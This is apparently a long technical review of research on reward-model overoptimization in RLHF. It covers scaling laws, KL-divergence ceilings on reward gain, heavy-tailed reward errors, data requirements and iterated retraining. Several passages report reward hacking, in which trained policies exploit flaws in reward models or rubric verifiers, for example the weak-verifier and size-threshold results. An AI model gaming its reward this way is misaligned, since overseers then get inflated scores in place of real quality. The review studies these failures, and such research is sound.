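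These findings are compatible with the 2022 laws because Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the distance a policy had moved, while Razin and colleagues plotted it against training time. When Razin and colleagues also looked at KL, policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL. Accuracy seems to increase the gold reward a policy gains for a given KL, while reward variance affects how quickly the policy moves, so a developer with a fixed training budget has to consider both. With best-of-n, only the reward model's ranking of responses matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

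Variance also depends on the policy, because it concerns the responses that policy is likely to write. In a second experiment, the best public reward model differed from one initial policy to another. A reward model's score on a general benchmark therefore only partly indicates how well it will train a particular model.

### Larger reward models, up to 2026

Later work mostly supports the finding that larger reward models train better policies, other things being equal. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), reward models with 160 million parameters consistently beat ones with 70 million over repeated rounds. The widest recent comparison is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes a verdict on which is better.

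The task was creative writing. The researchers trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as better, and used its verdicts to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained policies on fresh pairs of the policies' own stories, with a small judge picking the winner of each pair.

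For a 4B policy, the largest verdict-only judge, at 14B, worked best, so making the judge bigger than the policy helped. In a formula fitted to all the runs, each doubling of a verdict-only judge's size added about 136 Elo points, equivalent to winning 69% of comparisons according to the gold judge. Reasoning judges followed this pattern less regularly, and the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one. Each setup had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

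A judge's accuracy was again a poor predictor of how well it trained policies. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, yet the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. One reasoning judge trained better policies when it was 79% accurate than later in its own training, when it was 82% accurate. Another run showed clear overoptimization. Over 140 training steps, the policy's rating from its own judge rose by 163 Elo points, while its gold rating fell by 301.

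The study also shows how much can depend on the choice of gold model. The gold model was itself a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have shared the preferences of the verdict-only judges. When the researchers asked a different, much larger model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from verdict-only training 42 times, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated verdict-only policy began with the same line. Human readers would probably have objected, but the gold rating remained high. Raychev and colleagues therefore limited their main result to this gold model.

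In a second 2026 study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained policies on medical and science questions, with a model called a verifier checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three leading models from different companies checked the same answers, which reduced the dependence on any one judge. The researchers tracked how often all three found that an answer failed a criterion the verifier had newly marked as met.

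During medical training, that share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak verifier and stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The two verifiers differed in more than size, so these results are evidence about verifier quality in general. Even a strong verifier can't correct for qualities that the criteria leave out. Judges who saw the criteria preferred the trained policy, while judges who saw only the answers preferred the original model, because the trained policy had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

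### Larger policies, up to 2026

The effect of policy size is much less settled. Canale (2026) pointed out in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that the 2022 result is based on two policy sizes, and that most studies of how alignment changes with scale use only two to five.

Mahmoud and colleagues came closest to confirming this when they repeated the medical experiment with the weak verifier for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the share of wrongly credited criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

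Raychev and colleagues got mixed results from policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all trained with 4B judges. With a verdict-only judge, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. With a reasoning judge, the largest policy also had the highest peak, but it peaked much sooner, around step 130, compared with step 320 for the 4B policy and about step 460, near the end of the run, for the two smallest. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses faster, or they may just move farther with each step, in which case all four could have peaked at similar distances from their starting points, as in 2022. The surviving KL records weren't reliable enough to settle the question.

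Other studies measured reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked less, though the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the better of two reward designs. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the opposite trend in one environment, where hacking appeared only above a certain model size. The rate was 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for one with 14 billion.

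Some of this disagreement may come from differences in the kind of flaw being exploited. A policy can drift toward longer answers or more lists without understanding the reward model, so a small policy can do this as easily as a large one. In the environment with the size threshold, hacking appeared alongside the ability to predict what the evaluator would accept, which small models lacked. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their laws might break down once models could.

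## 2024 to 2026: why a square root appears and when it fails

Bai and colleagues' explanation of the square root applies only to a policy that has barely changed, but Anthropic and OpenAI trained policies far beyond that point. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a limit that also holds for large changes. For a broad class of rewards, no policy can increase its reward by more than a fixed multiple of d, and that multiple depends only on how the scores of the initial policy's responses are distributed.

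### A ceiling on reward

The proof needs one condition, that the scores have sub-Gaussian tails. Roughly, this means extreme scores are at least about as rare as under a normal distribution. More precisely, let g be the amount by which a response's score exceeds the initial policy's average. The scores are sub-Gaussian with scale σ if, for every number t, the average of e^(tg) over the initial policy's responses is at most e^(t²σ²/2). For normally distributed scores, the two sides are equal when σ is the standard deviation.

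The theorem is then

gain in reward ≤ σ√(2 KL), or σ√2 times d.

Aouad and colleagues give a short proof, which uses only the fact that KL is never negative:

1. Take any function f that assigns a number to each response. Build a comparison policy by multiplying each response's initial probability by e^f and dividing by Z, the average of e^f over the initial policy's responses, so that the probabilities sum to 1.
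2. The KL between the trained policy and this comparison policy equals the trained policy's KL from the initial policy, minus the trained policy's average f, plus log Z. Since it can't be negative, the average of f is at most KL + log Z.
3. Let f be t times g, for some positive t. The average of f is then t times the gain, and the sub-Gaussian condition keeps log Z at or below t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives: gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.
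4. This holds for every positive t, so use the one that makes the right side smallest, t = √(2 KL)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(KL/2), and they add up to σ√(2 KL).

For example, with σ = 1 and a KL of 8 nats, t = 2 and t = 8 both give a limit of 5 points, while t = 4 gives the tightest limit, 4 points. The derivation does not depend on the training method, so the same limit applies to PPO, best-of-n and any future algorithm.

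The theorem largely confirms Bai and colleagues' guess that a straight line in d limits the reward, but the line can be steeper than the one a policy starts on. The initial slope depends on the standard deviation of the scores, while the ceiling's slope depends on σ, which can be larger. In the earlier example, where the better of two responses starts at 1%, the standard deviation is 0.10, but the smallest σ that meets the condition is 0.33. The ceiling therefore rises by 0.46 points per unit of d, more than three times the initial slope, and the optimal policy reaches it when the better response's share is 99%.

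Any reward with a fixed minimum and maximum has a ceiling of this kind, because half the distance between them works as σ. Most reward models have no fixed maximum, as Mroueh points out, so the condition on the tails matters for them.

### Why normal scores give an exact line

When scores are normally distributed, the optimal policy lies exactly on the upper bound at every KL divergence, which may explain why measured curves look straight. The bound alone would not explain this, because a policy could stay far below it.

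Suppose the initial policy's scores have mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The policy that best satisfies the KL-penalized objective multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales. Multiplying a normal curve by an exponential produces another normal curve with the same width, moved to the right by σ²/λ. So the gain is σ²/λ. The KL between two normal curves of equal width is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², which here is σ²/(2λ²). Putting this KL into the ceiling gives

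σ√(2 × σ²/(2λ²)) = σ²/λ,

the same as the gain. This derivation nowhere assumes that the policy has changed only a little. With σ = 1 and λ = 0.2, the average score rises by 5 points at a KL of 12.5 nats. Half of the new policy's responses then score above 5, a level that the initial policy reached about once in 3.5 million responses.

The average gain over prompts with different score spreads is also a straight line in d, provided every prompt has normally distributed scores and the same λ. The average gain is then the mean of σ² divided by λ, and the average KL is the mean of σ² divided by 2λ², so the σ for the combined line is the root mean square of the prompts' spreads.

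This could explain the parallel lines in Anthropic's charts without assuming that the changes are small. If policies of different sizes produce responses with a similar spread of scores under the same preference model, they have about the same ceiling, and their curves will be parallel if they also reach a similar fraction of it. Developers could check the spread before training by scoring a sample of responses and computing the standard deviation. Bai and colleagues didn't report the slopes of their lines, so their charts aren't enough to test this explanation.

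Real scores are only roughly normal. Aouad and colleagues examined 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found that the scores had a longer lower tail on all four, with skewness between −0.22 and −0.75. *Catastrophic Goodhart* reports the same shape for a different reward model. A short upper tail should make the curve flatten at high KL, because the initial policy produces few outstanding responses for training to favor. OpenAI's 2022 proxy scores departed from their fitted curves in the opposite direction, so skewness can't be the only influence on the curve's shape.

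### Best-of-64 and fatter tails

Best-of-n comes close to the ceiling even though it does not multiply probabilities by e^(r/λ). With normally distributed scores and σ = 1, best-of-64 gains 2.34 points at 3.17 nats, which is 93% of the ceiling of √(2 × 3.17), or 2.52 points. An older result in statistics limits the expected maximum of n scores to σ√(2 log n), which is 2.88 here. Mroueh's version is tighter because it uses the full KL formula instead of log n.

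The square root depends on the normal distribution's thin upper tail. Mroueh also treats sub-gamma scores, whose upper tails may be as fat as an exponential distribution's. For these scores, the gain in reward is at most σ√(2 KL) + c × KL, where c measures how fat the tail is. When KL is large, the second term dominates, and reward can grow almost in proportion to KL. The table compares the best possible gains when the initial scores have a standard deviation of 1.

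| KL (nats) | d | Normal scores | Exponential scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.83 | 5.94 |
| 16 | 4 | 5.66 | 19.0 |

Raising the KL divergence from 4 to 16 nats doubles the reward gain if scores are normally distributed and more than triples it if they are exponentially distributed. A roughly straight line when reward is plotted against d is thus evidence that the preference model's scores have a thin upper tail on the initial policy's responses. Mroueh suggests that developers who want reward to grow faster than the square root of the KL divergence should look for an initial policy with a fatter upper tail of rewards, since a better algorithm can't produce that growth.

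### The Jeffreys formula

In May 2026, researchers at Apple offered an exact formula to replace the ceiling. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective satisfies

gain in reward = λ × [KL(trained, initial) + KL(initial, trained)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds KL in both directions. The formula follows from the optimal policy, which multiplies each initial probability by e^(r/λ)/Z. The score of any response is therefore λ times the log ratio of its trained probability to its initial probability, plus λ log Z. The average log ratio is KL(trained, initial) over the trained policy's responses and minus KL(initial, trained) over the initial policy's responses. Subtracting the initial policy's average score from the trained policy's removes λ log Z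 and leaves the formula, which holds for any distribution of rewards.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that their result disproves the square-root scaling reported by Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the earlier ceiling is unachievable. The normal case contradicts both statements. Each of the two KLs is then σ²/(2λ²), so the Jeffreys divergence is σ²/λ² and their formula gives a gain of σ²/λ, the same as the square-root formula.

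The new formula, in which the gain is λ times a divergence, still gives a square root for normal scores. The penalty weight λ falls along the curve because a policy needs a weaker penalty to move farther. For normal scores, λ equals σ/√(2 KL), and multiplying this by twice the KL gives σ√(2 KL).

The Jeffreys formula rules out the square root as an exact law for every reward. When the probability of the better of two responses rises from 1% to 50%, λ is 0.218 and the two KLs are 1.61 and 0.64, so the Jeffreys formula correctly gives a gain of 0.49 points. The square-root formula, with a standard deviation of 0.10, gives only 0.18. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, had described an approximate pattern in their own experiments, not an exact law for all rewards.

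The paper's more useful contribution is a way to estimate the best possible curve before training. A developer draws many responses from the initial policy, scores them, and weights each one by e^(r/λ). The weighted average score estimates the optimal policy's reward at that λ, and the same weights give its KL. Repeating this for many values of λ traces the curve. In the paper's tests, about 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough, although smaller values of λ needed more.

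They used the method to grade PPO, best-of-n with n up to 10,000, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a PPO variant that replaces the value function with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. In the safety task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered prompts meant to elicit harmful responses. In the summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts. The table gives the highest gain each algorithm reached within the range of KL for which they had estimated the limit. For PPO and GRPO, this is the best result from more than a dozen training configurations.

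| | Safety | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |

At every KL, best-of-n stayed close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO were well below it. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n for the same reward.

The near-tie between best-of-n and the limit is less informative at high KL. An estimate from 10,000 samples can't represent a KL above log 10,000, or 9.21 nats, because the most extreme weighting puts all the weight on a single sample. The safety curve ends at 9.14 nats, where the estimated optimal policy does little more than pick the best of the 10,000 samples, just as best-of-10,000 does. The true limit there is probably higher than the estimate, as the researchers' tests with smaller samples suggest. At lower KL the comparison is sound,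 and it shows considerable room for better training algorithms. Best-of-n is rarely a practical substitute at this scale, since it needs thousands of responses for every one it returns.

### When the reward is wrong

These limits apply to the score a policy trains on. Extending them to true quality requires an assumption about the reward model's errors.

Mroueh assumes that the proxy increasingly overrates responses as a policy moves away from its starting point. If the overrating grows at least in proportion to KL, the gain in gold reward is at most σ√(2 KL) minus a multiple of KL. Written in terms of d, the square root of KL, this bound has the same rising and falling shape as OpenAI's law for best-of-n. The match is not exact, because the KL in the subtracted term belongs to a policy trained on the gold reward. The decline follows directly from the assumption, so the result shows that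 the 2022 curves are mathematically coherent but doesn't explain why reward models overrate unfamiliar responses.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how a weaker penalty magnifies reward errors. The optimal policy multiplies probabilities by e^(r/λ), where λ is the penalty's weight. Overscoring a response by 1 point therefore multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored response by e^(1/λ), which is 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. They also prove that averaging n reward models shrinks the resulting loss in proportion to 1/√n if the models' errors average out to zero. That condition can fail, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, where averaging five reward models did not stop the policy from overusing lists.

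*Catastrophic Goodhart* examines a more extreme failure, in which the errors have a heavy upper tail, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in x. The average of e^(tg) is then infinite for every positive t, so the ceiling disappears. The paper proves that in this case a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL.

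For example, suppose the chance that a response's proxy reward exceeds x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. The initial policy then scores above a million once in 10¹⁸ responses. Suppose training raises this to once in 100,000 and leaves the other responses in their original proportions. These high-scoring responses average 1.5 million points, so the average proxy reward rises by about 15. The KL is only 0.0003 nats, because they are still too rare to add much to the average log ratio. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 points would take at least 112 nats.

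If the enormous scores come from errors, users gain nothing, since 99,999 responses in 100,000 are the same as before. A KL penalty or a KL target doesn't prevent this, because the policy's KL divergence from the original hardly increases. The paper doesn't claim that training will find such a policy, only that the penalty can't rule it out.

Its tests suggest that existing reward models don't have this problem. The researchers scored 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found no sign of a heavy upper tail. They also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one they found scored 1.9 points above the average response, but the Llama model was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A more powerful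 search might find worse cases. Rewards that don't come from a reward model could also be riskier. The paper gives the example of trading profits, which are known to have heavy tails.

Even when errors have thin tails, true quality can fall if the errors depend on it. The paper proves that weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit if errors have thin tails and are independent of quality, and quality itself has no upper limit. OpenAI's gold scores instead peaked and fell, which the paper attributes to errors that depend on quality.

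A variant of an example in the paper shows how such dependence does harm. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses correctly, but for middling ones, with quality between −1 and 1, it makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet about one response in 800 scores above 6 because of an error, while only one in a billion has a quality above 6. A policy trained to score above 6 will therefore write almost only middling responses.

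### How many comparisons a KL budget needs

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed the formula for the effect of data that OpenAI's researchers had not found in 2022. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL a policy may use, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is far below log M, the developer could move the policy farther and gain more. If K is far above log M, the data can't support the extra movement, and overoptimization becomes a risk.

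The theory treats alignment as choosing from a large pool of responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. The KL half of the limit is the ceiling already proved. For the data half, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Nothing is known about the rest of the pool, so choosing one of those is no better than choosing at random. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM relevant responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal scores grows with the square root of a logarithm. Together, the two halves give

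true gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The table shows this ceiling, in standard deviations, when every response is relevant to every prompt (p = 1).

| Comparisons | KL beyond which the ceiling stops rising | Ceiling at 8 nats | Ceiling at any KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.00 | 4.45 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 nats | 4.00 | 4.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 nats | 4.00 | 5.39 |

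A thousand times as much data raises the ceiling by 38% if KL is unlimited, but by less than 3% if KL is capped at 8 nats. The paper also describes a data collection method that comes within a constant factor of the ceiling by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses. With 100,000 comparisons, this ranks 447 responses, the best of which would be about 3 standard deviations above average.

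To test the half about data, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. For each of 1,000 prompts, it judged 300 pairs of responses written by a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy achieved at any n.

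The peaks followed √log M closely. R², the share of the variation that a fitted curve explains, was between 0.972 and 0.992 for all three proxy sizes. For the smallest proxy it was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a curve in √M and 0.571 for a straight line in M. The fit was almost as good when the researchers replaced best-of-n with weights of e^(r/λ), which imitate ideal reinforcement learning. R² was somewhat lower, between 0.947 and 0.963, when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels. The noisy condition is probably more realistic, since Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their crowdworkers 37% of the time.

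The evidence is strong for slow, logarithmic growth but weaker for the square root. Plain log M fit almost as well as √log M (R² of 0.990 versus 0.992), and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, so the two curves have nearly the same shape. Statistical tests did favor the square root for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

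The experiment also violates the proof's assumption that a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside the pair. Every test response answered a new prompt, so the proxies could succeed only by generalizing from the responses they had seen. The researchers describe p as a stylized measure of such generalization, but they did not measure it. The formula is therefore best read as a good empirical fit suggested by a simplified theory. The researchers did not test it with human labels or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

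Another assumption limits how far the formula applies to Anthropic's weekly retraining. The proof requires that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about the rewards in advance. If this held for Anthropic's data, increasing the helpfulness comparisons from 96,000 to 118,000 would have raised the ceiling by less than 1%. But Anthropic collected its later comparisons on responses that earlier preference models had already scored highly.

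Such selection can help far more than additional labels. If an earlier reward model ranked responses perfectly and each compared response were the best of 64, the best of 1,000 such responses would be the best of 64,000 original ones. The data limit would then rise as if there were 64 times as many comparisons. A real reward model ranks imperfectly, so the gain would be smaller. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive data collection to future work.

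### Whether a straight line means no new skills

Bai and colleagues suggested that as long as reward stays linear in d, RLHF is only favoring behavior the model already had. Later mathematics gives this idea little support. The optimal policy only reweights the initial policy's responses, however far it moves, and never produces a response that had zero probability under the initial policy. Whether reward is linear in d depends on the distribution of scores. Normal scores give a straight line at every distance and exponential scores give an upward curve, though both involve only reweighting.

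Researchers have since studied more directly whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills, mostly with mathematics problems. One hypothesis is that it mainly performs distribution sharpening, which makes a model's most likely responses even more likely. A simple version raises every probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of 4, a model that favors one answer over another by 60% to 40% would favor it by 84% to 16%. This makes the model more accurate if the answer it favors is right, but less accurate if that answer is wrong.

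*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared sharpening with training on correct answers, using the same reinforcement learning setup for both and changing only the reward. Sharpening rewarded responses for their log probability under the original model, while the other method rewarded correct final answers. On Math-500, a fairly easy test, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model started at 58% correct. Training on correct answers raised its accuracy to 67%. Sharpening raised it to about 64% at best, but accuracy then collapsed to 20% because the model learned to write ever shorter responses, which have higher total probabilities.

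Beam search, which sharpens without any training by looking for the most probable response during generation, did better on this test, reaching 69%. But on hard competition problems, beam search and a related sampling method did worse than ordinary sampling from a 4-billion-parameter model, while training on correct answers clearly helped. When a model's most probable answer is usually wrong, improving it evidently requires outside information about which answers are right.

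Training on correct answers also improved pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Reweighting solutions the original model could already write can have the same effect, so this improvement alone doesn't establish that the model learned new skills. For example, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of solving it within 16 attempts. If reweighting raises its success rate to 20%, that chance becomes 97%. Mittal and colleagues' results show that reinforcement learning does more than amplify a model's existing preferences, but they don't establish that it teaches new abilities.

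In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies their model knew. They invented an arithmetic task with scrambled number names, so that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could not rely on what it had memorized. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forward. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backward. The researchers first trained the model on worked examples of two to five steps, then used reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps.

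Models that had seen only forward solutions leveled off at about 60% correct, and those that had seen only backward solutions at about 50%. Models that had seen both kinds, with one chosen at random for each problem, rose to at least 95%. Most of this improvement came from learning which strategy suited which problem. A smaller part came from carrying out the strategies more reliably on problems longer than any in their worked examples. The researchers saw no new strategy emerge, so whether the models gained "new skills" depends on whether the term includes better use of known strategies or only the invention of new ones. The task was narrow and the model small, so larger models might behave differently.

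A straight line in d would not distinguish these cases. In the earlier two-response example, the curve was nearly straight when the better response started at 50% and bent upward when it started at 1%. If the two responses stand for a right and a wrong strategy, the model learned only to use a strategy it already had in both cases. Yet under Bai and colleagues' test, the first improvement would count as existing behavior and the second as something new.

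## 2023 to 2026: what repeated retraining achieves and where it falls short

Developers adopted repeated retraining before anyone had compared different ways of doing it. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 1.4 million human comparisons for its chat models in 14 weekly batches. That was about 64 times as many comparisons as Anthropic's weekly retraining had produced in 2022.

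Like Anthropic, Meta wanted its reward models to keep up with the policy's changing responses, so before each round of training it gathered comparisons of responses from its latest policies. It collected comparisons every week but trained only five successive versions of the policy.

Discarding old data made the third version worse at writing rhyming poems. At that stage, Meta trained each policy by sampling several responses to a prompt and fine-tuning on the one with the highest score. It trained the third version only on responses from the second. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data. Touvron and colleagues say that this fixed the problem but give no figures.

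The comparisons also became harder as the policies improved. Annotators recorded how much better the preferred response was, and the share of near ties grew sharply. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators 81% of the time when one response was significantly better, but only 55% of the time on near ties. A comparison from a late batch was therefore probably less useful for training the reward model than one from an early batch.

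Llama 2 doesn't show how much the retraining itself helped, because the data changed too. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, and Meta asked annotators for harder prompts as the project went on. The reward models also remained an imperfect measure of progress, giving Llama 2 a larger lead over ChatGPT than GPT-4 did when judging the same matchup. Human raters, who saw different prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2 model 36% of the time and ChatGPT about 32% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

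Few groups outside large companies could afford this much human labor. *RLHF Workflow*, an open recipe by Dong, Xiong and colleagues, replaces the annotators with a preference model trained on public datasets. In each round, the current policies write new responses, the preference model picks the better ones, and the policy learns from all the comparisons collected so far. Dong and colleagues justify the repetition by citing Anthropic's figures, in which the policies had moved more than 25 nats from the initial policy, too far for a fixed dataset to cover the responses they wrote.

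Each round of this recipe generates new responses, but the same preference model judges them. If that model overrates lists, it will do so in every round, with no person to correct it. Dong and colleagues suggest that the method works anyway because a model that judges responses usually generalizes better than one that writes them.

### Four rounds with a simulated human

Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi compared ways of retraining under controlled conditions in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters.

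In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset, and the gold model picked the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then used PPO to train a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, repeated nearly every setup with eight random seeds, and scored the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions. They varied three parts of the procedure.

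| Choice | Options | Outcome after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward given to the policy | Latest reward model; average or lowest score from all of them; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with 70M reward models; combining scores helped more with 160M ones |
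| Starting point for each policy | Initial policy; previous round's policy; a blend of the two | The initial policy was the most robust |

With only one round of comparisons, gold reward collapsed once KL passed about 200 nats, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL, regardless of how the comparisons were chosen, as long as each policy started from the initial policy.

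This result fills a gap in Anthropic's evidence. Pooling gives the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, so its advantage could come from quantity alone. The extra data probably mattered a lot, since OpenAI's reward models barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. But a reward model trained only on the latest round had no more data than the first one, and it still prevented the collapse. So the improvement must have come from which responses the gold model compared. Anthropic's equal-size experiment supported the same conclusion, but half of its new data came from best-of-n sampling instead of RLHF policies.

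The policy each round started from mattered as much as the data. When each round continued from the previous policy, training overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, and average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attributed this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, which limited how much later rounds could improve it. Starting each round from a blend of the weights of the previous round's starting and final policies gave steady gains on average, but it did not recover the most overoptimized runs.

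Anthropic had already made both of the better choices in 2022, when it pooled all its comparisons and started every weekly policy from the initial one. Its setup differed from the simulation mainly in the share of fresh data. In the simulation's fourth round, three quarters of the pooled comparisons came from trained policies, while online comparisons made up only about 19% of Anthropic's final helpfulness data.

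An alternative to storing and retraining on ever more data is to combine the reward models from successive rounds. With 70M-parameter reward models, averaging the scores of all the models so far did no better than using the latest one. With 160M-parameter models, using either the average or the lowest score came close to matching the results of pooling the data by the fourth round. Both sizes are much smaller than the models used in deployed systems.

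Some overoptimization remained in every setup. The average scores from the proxy and gold models moved closer together with each round, but averages can hide large errors on a minority of responses, so the researchers also compared the full distributions of scores, using a statistic that is zero when they are identical. At high KL, the distributions moved apart again in every round, most quickly in the first.

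### Why the gains shrink

Wolf and colleagues found that most methods improved little after the third round. But under OpenAI's formula for k rounds, the fourth round should be able to add as much improvement as the first.

The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, which was the worst option in the simulation. But the simulation didn't fairly test the formula's best case, which requires every round to stop at its peak. The simulated rounds all ran for 6,000 steps, and many went well past their peaks. Continuing from a policy that had stopped in time might have worked better, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart.

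The formula doesn't describe the restarting method, because a policy that returns to its starting point each round never accumulates distance. Later rounds can help only by improving the reward model, and even a perfect reward model can't take the policy beyond what a single training run can achieve. Each round also adds proportionally less data. Pooling doubles the number of comparisons in the second round but increases it by only a third in the fourth, and the 2026 logarithmic law for data implies smaller gains each time.

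Restarting therefore removes any bad behavior the previous policy had learned, but also any good behavior that training with the new reward model doesn't restore.

### When a policy shapes its own reward model

In repeated retraining, the policy writes the responses from which its next reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this can keep the process from ever reaching a good policy. They describe a loop:

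1. The reward model overrates some kind of response, typically one that was rare in its training data.
2. The policy can't distinguish an inflated score from real quality, so it writes more responses of that kind.
3. The next batch of comparisons comes largely from those responses, and the reward model learns from them.
4. Even if it corrects the error, the policy has moved into unfamiliar territory, where it finds other responses to exploit.

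The paper calls the resulting failure "alignment collapse", and its abstract describes self-reinforcing errors. The loop above is closer to a series of corrections, in which the reward model fixes the last error while the policy finds the next. If the labels are accurate, new comparisons should correct an error once the policy exploits it. The problem can continue only if the reward model cannot represent the correction or loses old corrections as it learns new ones.

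A reward model that is too simple can make the policy overshoot repeatedly, even with retraining. Suppose responses improve with length up to 200 words and then get worse, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. After training on comparisons of short responses, it rewards length, and a long training run pushes the policy far past 200 words. After retraining on comparisons of those long responses, it penalizes length, and the policy overshoots in the other direction. A reward model that could represent a peak at 200 words would let the policy stop there.

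Gauthier and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulation where the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space and true quality had a single sharp peak. The reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent samples. Over 4,000 rounds, the policy first approached the peak and then drifted away. Widening the layers to 256 units largely prevented this drift. Increasing the number of recent samples used for training from 1 to 500 did not help consistently, but keeping every past sample brought the policy close to the peak.

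A larger reward model and pooled data removed most of the problem in the simulation, and Anthropic used both in 2022. The objection applies most strongly to systems that use a small reward model or discard old comparisons. Whether a 52-billion-parameter model is large enough depends on how complicated human preferences are, which a simulation with a single peak can't show.

### A correction for shortsighted training

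Gauthier and colleagues also propose a change to the training objective. They treat retraining as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by learning from the policy's output. Ordinary training ignores the second move. A farsighted policy would instead maximize

effective reward = current score + effect of the response on future scores.

The second term estimates how training the next reward model on a response would change the rewards that the policy goes on to collect. Computing it exactly is impractical for a large model. In the simplest approximation, where every response has a known true quality, the correction is

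−(score − true quality) × sensitivity,

where sensitivity measures how strongly training on a response changes that response's own score. Overrated responses lose points and underrated ones gain them.

Developers don't know a response's true quality, so the researchers devised a version that compares two successive reward models. If retraining lowers a response's score from 3.0 to 2.6, the correction is −0.4 times a chosen weight. The idea is that a score that falls after retraining was probably too high before and may still be too high.

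They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short responses to one prompt, and the training code selected the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. The policy learned from that response, and the reward model learned from comparing it with a reference response. Another model then judged the finished policies' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

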